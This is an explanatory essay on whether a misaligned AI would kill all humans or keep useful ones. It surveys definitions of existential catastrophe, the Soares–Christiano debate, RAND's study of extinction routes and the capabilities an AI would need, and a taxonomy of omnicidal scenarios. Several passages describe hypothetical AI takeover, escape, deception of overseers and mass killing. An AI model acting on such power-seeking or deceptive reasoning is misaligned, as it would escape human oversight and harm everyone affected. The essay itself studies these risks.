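# Would AI kill everyone, or keep the people it finds useful? Extinction, disempowerment, replacement and selection by usefulness

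## What the possible outcomes are and how they differ

An artificial intelligence (AI) capable of ending humanity might kill everyone, or it might keep the people it can use. The outcome depends on whether the AI needs people for anything and whether it places any value on their survival for its own sake. It depends just as much on who controls the AI, because those people could also decide who is worth keeping.

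*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. It follows the idea through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew systematic attention to it after 2000. Two terms recur in the recent literature. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI could be one without being the other, but the gravest scenarios usually involve an AI that is both.

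Writers use "the end of humanity" to mean different things, and some surveys of researchers combine extinction and loss of control in a single question. Someone who wants to know whether useful people would survive has to consider these outcomes separately.

### Extinction and the wider idea of existential catastrophe

Extinction means that every human being is dead and none will follow. Existential catastrophe is a broader term for an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope, from one person to a local group to all of humankind, and by intensity, which is either endurable or terminal. A terminal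 harm kills its victims or permanently cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance to live as they would wish. His examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement, so an outcome could count as existential for him even if everyone survived it.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value.

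Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that some futures with living people in them look about as bad as early extinction, so the word "extinction" doesn't cover every outcome of concern. Her examples include a permanent world tyranny and a war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence. She specifies early extinction because humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down, so the disaster must lie in dying out early.

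*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the elimination of humanity, in a broad sense, into three outcomes that may overlap. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can still challenge those decisions and take back the job of making them.

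Under this scheme, extinction needs a separate argument that is hard to make. It has to show that some AI-driven process does real damage, that the damage spreads, that attempts to stop it fail, and that survival and recovery then fail too. People live all over the planet, and some depend less on modern infrastructure than others. An AI that wrecked every government and power grid would still need another way to kill the people who could live without them.

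Sienicki and Sienicki also write the risk as a sum. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI, and let E mean that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The first term is the probability of the disaster people usually picture, multiplied by the chance that it leads to one of the endpoints. The second term covers endpoints reached without such a disaster, most obviously through a slow loss of influence. Anyone who estimates only the first term is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the second is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula as a way to structure an estimate and put no numbers into it.

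### Why losing power might count as a catastrophe

It is not obvious that a living, comfortable population has suffered anything on the scale of extinction. The most careful short treatment is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a six-premise argument about what could happen by 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over humans would do for those plans.
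2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

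Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95%, assuming the other five hold. The main objection to it is that very intelligent systems might all arrive at good aims, so the future would lose little under their rule. He is unconvinced by the version of this objection which holds that some aims are simply right and that any sufficiently intelligent mind will see this. If engineers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to try to win or to relieve poverty. He finds it harder to assess other reasons for expecting aims to converge, such as the gains that intelligent agents might find in cooperating. He also mentions, but does not pursue, the hope that the AI systems might be conscious and have good lives, or might share some human aims. He says he has not thought about this premise very much, so the 95% is better read as a firm intuition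 than as the result of an argument.

The premise covers only disempowerment that people did not choose. Carlsmith leaves open that humanity might one day rightly decide to share power with AI systems. He objects to systems that force the arrangement on people.

### Takeover, replacement and instrumental use

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Carlsmith's fifth premise is close to this, but he requires the outcome to be permanent and allows it to be the combined result of many separate systems. He also considers an intermediate state in which people keep some power but cannot remove a misaligned AI, perhaps because it has too many backup copies to destroy. He doubts that this state would be stable.

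Replacement means that AI systems or other successors take humanity's place, with or without killing anyone. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter. Ord's definition focuses on humanity but does not exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, according to a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. The people whom the successors displace may reasonably still consider it a catastrophe.

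Instrumental use means keeping people because they serve some other aim, not for their own sake. It leads to selection by usefulness when whoever holds power decides how to treat each person, including whether they live or die, by what their work or cooperation is worth. That worth is weighed against the person's upkeep cost, which is the resources needed to feed, house, supervise and make room for them.

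These ideas can apply to the same future. A takeover might end in extinction or in a large human population under AI rule. Instrumental use explains why some people are alive, rather than how the world ends up. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence, including "conquerors", in which AIs get rid of humans, "descendants", in which AIs replace them gracefully, and "zookeeper", in which an AI keeps some of them around.

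| Outcome | Who is alive | Who holds power | Why survivors survive | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No one | AI systems, other successors, or no one | There are none | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Some people, perhaps many | Local groups, if anyone | The disaster missed them, or they adapted | No; a long collapse that people can still reverse is a different outcome |
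| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly everyone | AI systems, or institutions that no longer answer to the public | Nothing in the process requires their deaths | No; a temporary loss of influence does not qualify |
| AI takeover | Anything from no one to nearly everyone | Misaligned AI systems | The AI cares about them, needs them, or gains too little from killing them | Perhaps at first, if people keep some means of resistance |
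| Replacement | No one, a remnant, or everyone | The successors | The successors tolerate or value them | Only while enough people remain and still have a say |
| Instrumental use | Those whose work or cooperation repays their upkeep | An AI, or people who command one | They are useful | Possibly, if the holder of power still depends on them |

The fourth column matters most for whether an AI would keep the people it finds useful. A person whom an AI keeps alive for her work may not stay safe when robots become cheaper, unlike someone it keeps alive because it cares about people.

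### Sudden events, slow losses and who is acting

Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event, the point at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or ruins its prospects. She contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up and weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. In a thought experiment set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The figures are not forecasts, but the scenario shows how harms that nobody would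 call existential on their own could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's slow path still ends with a crash, but people could be permanently disempowered without one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people make a series of individually reasonable decisions to let automated systems handle things, and end up with formal authority they can no longer use in practice. Economies, states and cultures could stop depending on people in this way without any takeover, which is called gradual disempowerment.

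A slower process probably allows more sorting of people by usefulness. Over decades, whoever is gaining power has many chances to notice whose work they still need, whereas a plan that kills everyone within days leaves no time to find out who is useful.

The outcomes also differ in who or what causes them. An AI may act for its own aims, people may use an AI that obeys them, or society may drift into an outcome nobody chose. Bostrom described a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humankind, a small group that controls the first superintelligence and shapes the world to its own taste, and a future civilisation that gradually and irrevocably evolves away from everything people value. Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking AI and leaves out cases where AI puts power into the wrong human hands. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, misuse can begin with a system that works exactly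 as intended, so making AI obedient would not by itself protect people from its owner. These cases matter greatly to the question of usefulness, because human rulers' choices about whom to keep need not closely follow productivity. An owner might spare relatives and allies who do no useful work, or kill useful people out of hatred.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

If an AI killed most people and kept fifty thousand in comfortable enclosures, this human zoo would not be extinction, since Sienicki and Sienicki hold that even a small surviving population rules that out. It would be permanent disempowerment if the captives could never get free, and Bostrom and Ord would both call it an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its potential. On Greaves's approach, that judgment could change if the AI went on to create vast numbers of other beings with good lives,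 because the future might then keep much of its value, even though the captives would be no better off. Whether the AI is using the captives instrumentally depends on why it keeps them. If it keeps them to study, for example, they are safe for as long as it has something to learn from them.

Suppose the AI scans people's brains without their consent and lets their bodies die. On a biological definition, the human species is extinct, however many scans exist. One definition that Greaves considers refers instead to the early extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom uses "upload" for a mind moved from a brain to a computer with its memories, values and consciousness intact, and a society of running uploads would count as such life. A stored scan that has not been run has no experiences, though someone might run it later. People also dispute whether the scanned person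 has died, which affects any forecast that counts deaths.

Painless mass sterilisation would kill nobody, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a population unable to reproduce is not yet extinct. Whether it goes extinct depends on assumptions about biology and technology, since stored embryos or a cure might prevent it. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost in an immediate and painless extinction, so on her account the absence of suffering does little to reduce the loss. She also notes that people who judge outcomes by their effect on particular individuals may be less sure how bad extinction is. They could still object to sterilisation because of its effect on living people, many of whom wanted children.

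The definitions differ most on a case where ten billion people have excellent health, plenty of money and no influence over anything that matters. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this permanent disempowerment if nobody could reverse it. They would call it existential only if the loss were extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, which they say involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Carlsmith would very probably call it a catastrophe if nobody had chosen it. For Greaves, the typical non-extinction catastrophe involves a massive fall in the number or welfare of future people, and the people in this case are doing well. She might still find a large loss if their rulers prevented a much bigger and better future, and she allows that things other than welfare could count. The main question is whether self-government has value apart from the good lives it tends to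 produce.

Whether a worldwide labour camp is terminal in Bostrom's sense depends on how long it lasts. Permanent enslavement is terminal. A Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity as a whole, though he says it could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. People inside the camp could not tell which kind they were in, because its permanence would become clear only afterwards. Greaves raises this problem for any definition based on how events actually turn out. She prefers to ask how much an event lowers the expected value of the future, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. By that measure, a camp that looked very likely to last would count as a catastrophe from the start.

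The camp also shows a limit of these terms. Suppose the rulers kill the three-quarters of humanity they cannot use, and the remaining quarter overthrows them and rebuilds. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions might not count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential survives. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom on similar grounds. It argues that genocide is an existential threat even when the killers do not finish, because they mean to remove some ways of being human from the earth permanently. Bostrom does include genocide in his scheme, as a terminal harm with local scope, and an attempt to remake humanity does not always curtail its future. But the objection is strong when applied to selection by usefulness. Six billion people could be killed for being useless, and the event could still fall outside the category that researchers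 in this field worry about most, so an estimate of existential risk cannot replace an estimate of how many people would die, or which ones.

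## The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, and whether it could

People who expect AI to kill everyone, rather than keep the people it finds useful, mostly argue that it would do so out of indifference. They assume that the AI is pursuing some other goal, that people are in its way, and that it is powerful enough to kill them, but not that it hates them. Whether an AI could kill everyone is a separate dispute.

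### The argument in four premises

The best-known short statement comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answers a series of objections from an imaginary sceptic. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

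1. The AI's aims give no weight to human welfare or survival.
2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more matter, more energy and more security against interference.
3. People use matter and energy, and they could build a rival AI.
4. The AI is strong enough to take what people have, or to remove them, at a cost smaller than the gain.

It follows that the AI kills everyone, or does things that leave nobody able to live.

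The second premise applies to a very wide range of aims. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make paper clips would both achieve more with more computers and power stations, and neither would get much done after someone switched it off. In Bostrom's extreme example, which the Associated Press retold in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into factories.

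Soares supports the third premise by arguing that living things store a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. The boost would be brief, but an AI that planned to spread through the universe might value even a short head start, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

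The sceptic asks why the AI would take the small amount of energy in the biosphere when it could mine asteroids. Soares replies that an AI that enclosed the Sun to capture its output would freeze the Earth, so it could kill everyone without touching them. He adds that an indifferent AI has no reason to choose between sources. It would take the biosphere's energy as well as the asteroids and the Sun if it gained more energy than it used in collecting it.

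People also pose a threat, even to a superintelligence that could easily beat them, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt, especially as they would try to evade the surveillance. A commenter on his post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each living person, since the guards would only be more copies of machinery it already had everywhere. The objection weakens the security motive for killing people if the AI is in full control, but matters less if it is still in the middle of a struggle and may have no guards to spare.

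### Why the conclusion depends on complete indifference

A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let G be what the AI gains by taking the resources people use and ending the threat they pose, let K be the cost of doing so, and let V be whatever people's survival is worth to the AI. It removes them, or lets them die, when:

G − K > V

For an indifferent AI, V is zero, so any gain, however small, is enough. This is why Soares can concede that the biosphere holds little energy by cosmic standards and still reach his conclusion. But sparing people would use almost none of a mature superintelligence's resources, so even a very small V would reverse the result.

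The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, and Soares accepts this. After readers objected, he added a note saying that the post covers only a truly indifferent AI. He acknowledges that a full argument for extinction also has to show that the AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which he believes but doesn't defend there. He thinks getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the aims its developers intend.

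If developers can't reliably control an AI's aims, those aims will probably differ from theirs, but the AI could still give human survival some weight. Soares himself considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He takes little comfort from this, because such an AI might replace people with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing them. He compares this to humans who set out to preserve nature. Given enough power, they might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and it would no longer be the nature they started with.

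An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them to run its power stations, so V also has to include their usefulness. The argument therefore applies in full only to an AI that has no use for people, and a lot could happen before an AI reached that point.

### Three causes of death

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but that pure indifference was a less likely cause than several others. Between them, he and Soares describe three ways an AI could cause deaths: it could kill people in order to win, its industry could make the planet unlivable, or it could want people dead.

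Killing people to win a conflict is most plausible for a fairly weak AI. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might find no other reliable way to stop them from resisting. People could also die in a conflict between several powerful AI systems, each of which might seize resources from people or build at reckless speed. Moving a few days sooner would gain AI systems little as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of resources. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

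An AI could kill people as a by-product of pursuing other goals, without fighting them. If it expanded its industry as fast as possible, it would wreck the human habitat. Christiano considers a ruined climate a more important and more plausible danger than an AI enclosing the Sun. Soares gave a similar account in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026. He expects escaped AI systems to make the world uninhabitable for people if they have any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to maintain a safe habitat for people.

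An AI might also have a positive preference that conflicts with human survival. It might dislike people, as Christiano suggests, or it might want Earth in particular as a giant data centre. In the second case, human deaths could look like a by-product of the AI's pursuit of resources, but resources from elsewhere would not satisfy it.

These causes would threaten some people more than others. An AI that kills to win has the most reason to attack people who can resist it, and it may stop once it has won. Pollution or the end of farming would kill people whichever side they had taken, though those with supplies and shelter would last longer. An AI that wanted people dead would search for the last survivors, and an AI that feared the survivors would build a rival might do the same.

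### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or a collapse of civilisation.

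They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and live all over the planet. This dispersal is a serious obstacle to killing everyone. Vermeer reckons that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. But dispersal does not protect humans completely. Some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped them out if they had happened today, according to the academic review *Extinction of the human species*.

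In the team's analysis, nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Vermeer considers what would happen if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not reach everyone because people live in too many places. They would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland with radiation. He thinks some people would probably survive and could continue the species.

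An AI would also struggle to start such a war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND considered that a government might put AI into its nuclear decision-making, or that an AI might deceive the officials who decide or take control without permission. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to lead to extinction. But it warned that the present safeguards would protect people less if governments gave AI a role in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

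The team took disease more seriously. They thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but many communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would then have to reach each of those communities or kill the people in them another way. RAND could neither show that this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

The team concluded that climate change caused by carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry could make enough of other, far more powerful greenhouse gases to heat the whole planet beyond what people can survive. RAND called this a true extinction threat and said it might disprove its own hypothesis. The obstacle is that someone would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale while hiding its purpose and effects. The team was also unclear about what AI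 would contribute.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by these means:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The team judged that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

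To operate without human maintainers, AI systems would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and extend their own hardware, power and factories without human labour. Today's AI is nowhere near this. RAND expected that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. A weak AI has the most reason to kill large numbers of people in order to win, but it probably also needs human engineers, so it would have to stop well short of killing everyone and avoid killing the people it needs.

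Soares expects robotics to remove that limit. He told CNN that once robots can build power plants, factories and more robots, they amount to a new mechanical form of life, and that humans may pass the point of no return without noticing. Elon Musk, whose robots Soares had in mind, has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling them to consumers, according to the same report, and robots that can build other robots without human help are even further off.

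RAND's requirement that the AI must have extinction as its objective is harder to accept. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the routes his team studied. Secretly making enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone, for example, would have to be deliberate. But an AI could also kill everyone by covering the land with machinery, without having extinction as its objective, and it wouldn't need secrecy if nobody could stop it. RAND's three routes leave out this kind of death, which is the one Soares stresses. An AI could also adopt extinction as a step towards some other aim, for example to ensure that no one could build a rival.

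The study's hypothesis also makes its results easy to overstate. Even if the team had found no conclusive scenario, they would have shown only that they couldn't describe a sure way to cause extinction, not that it was improbable. RAND noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. The survivors of one disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one.

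### Laboratories, supply chains and the missing details

The question of how AI could kill everyone reached a wide public in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that this could happen. When reporters asked how, Coxon admitted that he found specific scenarios very hard to convey, and several scientists saw the lack of detail as a reason for doubt.

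Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, objects in Scripps News that a design for a dangerous organism is not enough to produce one. Laboratory work depends on sequence, temperature, order and environment, and one misplaced step can ruin it. If a good design were enough, he argues, inventing drugs would be easy. He also points out that blueprints for chemical weapons have long been public, yet such weapons are rare because laws, police and supply chain controls work well.

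Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, replied that an AI would not need a body. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more intelligent and strategic system might trick a scientist into making and releasing something lethal. Soares suggested that it could use an automated laboratory instead of relying on a scientist. These replies show how an AI might get round its lack of a body, but the difficulty that Xing described remains, because a human assistant's experiments can also fail, and each failure gives somebody another chance to notice.

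How much protection this gives depends on how good AI becomes at planning and correcting experiments. AI researcher Toby Walsh, who ranked five doomsday scenarios that month, cited a Stanford experiment in which scientists used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a laboratory then synthesised. He still doubted that a pandemic would kill everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* Viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, because one that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread. Natural diseases behave this way, but RAND was less confident that designed ones would have to.

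Two of the sceptics drew different lessons about nuclear weapons from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Stuxnet got in only because someone carried it there on a USB drive. Walsh took Stuxnet as evidence that isolation can fail. He thinks the remaining arsenals could kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine and nuclear winter, which would still be far from extinction.

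Khlaaf also objects that no observation could prove claims of extinction wrong. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases policy on it. Soares considers the details irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons, which might be better than any people have.

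Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told the news agency AFP in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that chimpanzees would probably be unable to list all the ways humans could wipe them out. Walsh regards this as the hardest scenario to argue against, and his main answer is that AI systems superior to humans in every domain still seem some way off.

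The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reason not to treat RAND's three routes as a complete list, but it doesn't show that a lethal route exists. It can also make the fourth premise true by definition. If "superintelligence" means a mind that can overcome any obstacle, then it could kill everyone, and the question becomes whether anyone will ever build one. Walsh raises a related doubt, that the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with power. He thinks even a brilliant AI would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it had remade the planet. His objection is persuasive if the AI has to work through human institutions, but much less so if it has already taken control of them.

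Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can test whether AI systems run laboratories unaided, deceive their supervisors, or keep machinery working without human help. Vermeer notes that developers have already seen signs of scheming and deception. Russell told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that a contributor to *MIT Technology Review* saw no realistic pathway from present capabilities to everyone's death. Soares doesn't need to dispute this, because his argument is about systems that don't exist yet.

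Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help AI laboratories recruit a certain type of person. He may be right about recruitment, but that would not affect whether the arguments' premises are true.

### What happens after the first blow

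*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that RAND considered the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, which the Observatory puts at about 0.01% of the population. An AI might win control with a similar show of strength, or by manipulating what people believe, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

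This is an effective answer to the point about dispersal. In RAND's analysis, isolated communities survive because an attacker can't reach them before its own support collapses. A self-sufficient AI with no human opponents left could keep returning to them. It could also start with ordinary tools, since past genocides required little technology once the killers controlled a population. A commenter complained that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had asked only about methods of extinction, and wanted it to name a strategy that RAND had missed. The complaint is fair with respect to RAND's question, but whether people would survive an AI takeover also depends on what happens after the first attack.

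The reply also changes the motive an AI would need. Once it has won, it no longer has to kill for victory, so further deaths would have to come from its industry, a wish to be rid of people, or fear of a future rival. The Observatory says that extinction would follow "if desired". Its own example shows control without extinction, since the Germans took the Netherlands with most of its inhabitants still alive. Control makes extinction much easier to carry out, but whether the AI would want it still depends on the first premise.

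### Scenarios in which an AI does not make the decision

An AI choosing to kill everyone for its own reasons is only one way AI could be involved in extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad paths, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios more finely. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and groups cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It includes a short story for each category about how events might unfold.

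| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels and machinery, and most people starve |
| States | Armies hand their defences to drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation, and each attack triggers another |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one company releases a deadly disease |
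| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity dead use simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack |
| AI systems | An AI escapes, wins a war with the help of human allies, and later kills the survivors |

Only the last story begins with an AI intending to kill. The others could happen even if every AI did what its owners asked. Several people who spoke to reporters in 2026 also put more weight on human decisions. Russell thought misuse by people was the greater risk over the next year or two. Walsh thought the most probable scenario was a society that slowly breaks down through job losses, misinformation, political hatred and the replacement of human relationships with artificial ones.

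Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities to their five categories, so AI's place as one of the five doesn't imply a one-in-five chance. Their sorting method also favours human causes. When a scenario fits several categories, they place it in the earliest one that applies, and AI comes last on the list. A war in which both a government and an AI intended mass killing would therefore count as the government's. They also count an intention to kill some people as the origin of an omnicide if almost everyone dies as a result, so the states in their story need not have intended to kill almost everyone. Because omnicide here means killing "almost all" people rather than everyone, some of these scenarios could leave the few thousand survivors whom Vermeer thinks enough to revive the species. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because it involves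 no killing.

The killing in these stories is sometimes selective. The robotics company that releases the disease has a vaccine for its own employees and hopes to bargain with it. In the story about AI systems, the people who side with the AI survive the war, and it gives them pleasant and entertaining lives. At first it needs them to help run its economy. Then it builds enough robots to do without them, and they don't notice, because by then they can't investigate such things. It then begins to use the living world, including them, as fuel and building material.

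## Reasons an AI might spare people it does not need

Once an AI can run its own factories and has no human opponents left, people are of no practical use to it. Their survival then depends on whether it has some other reason to spare them. In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano says he thinks an extremely weak reason could be enough, because killing people would gain the AI so little.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

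Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing people. The gain is so small because he compares it with everything the AI could ever collect by spreading through space, which is far more than the matter and energy on Earth. By sparing people, the AI would lose more from delay, because it would have to expand industry slowly enough to keep the planet habitable. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

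While the AI waits, more galaxies move out of its reach. The loss is roughly:

share lost ≈ length of the delay ÷ time over which the resources slip away

If the resources were lost steadily over ten billion years, a round figure used for illustration, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of them, which lies between Christiano's two figures. A year's delay would lose one part in ten billion. Even if the resources were lost a hundred times faster, a month's delay would lose less than one part in a billion. Christiano adds that the delay might be only hours or days if AI develops as explosively as Soares's institute tends to expect, which would make the loss from sparing people even smaller.

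The gain is so small that almost any preference about people outweighs it. Even a faint wish for them to live or die would decide whether they survive. Christiano calls this the crux and complained that Soares had not engaged with it. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

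AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and distinguishes three levels of protection. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI with a very faint preference for human survival might therefore save people but destroy the Earth's environment.

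In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes how an AI could keep people alive as it expands. It would expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. He expects the pause to last less than a year and probably less than a month. After that, giving humanity an entire star for the long term would take less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources.

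### Where a small preference could come from

Training might leave an AI with a trace of kindness. In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano uses "kindness" to mean using some resources to give weaker beings what they actually want. He estimates that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to this, while a trillionth, a million times less, might be enough to save people. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they developed this kindness without anyone trying to make them kind. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well or at least appearing to. Christiano also thinks training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a trace of kindness so small that it doesn't hold the AI back.

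He thinks the arguments against AI kindness could bring its probability down to 50% or somewhat lower, but not close to zero. He finds the argument about timing most compelling. Most of human evolution happened before humans were very clever, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness kept reducing the AI's reward, training would eventually remove it.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes it as plausible that an AI trained on human writing would regard humans much as people might regard a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources. The comparison assumes that the AI has picked up this attitude as well as the ability to describe it.

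Someone else might also reward the AI for keeping people alive. In the simplest case, the AI later meets an alien civilisation that would give it something in return for living humans. Christiano mentions a stranger possibility, in which an advanced civilisation runs simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to spare people.

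A stranger reason is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that never meet. Two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange messages, yet each able to work out roughly how the other reasons. Suppose people have kept control of their AI in one, and an AI has taken over the other. The people might decide to use a little of their territory for whatever such an AI wants, provided that AIs in its position spare their humans. The AI could never reach that territory or check how it was used. It would spare its humans because it expects the distant people to base their decision on a prediction of what AIs like it do.

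A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, does not require predicting what a particular partner will do. If the universe contains many agents that think alike, an agent's own choice is evidence about what the others choose. An AI that spares the weak therefore has some reason to expect that similar agents elsewhere are sparing whatever it values. Christiano finds such arguments quite strong when the sacrifice is tiny. Soares said that evidential cooperation looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he examined it closely. Another participant pointed out that an AI can trade with distant humans only if some of them control their own AI, since otherwise they have nothing to offer.

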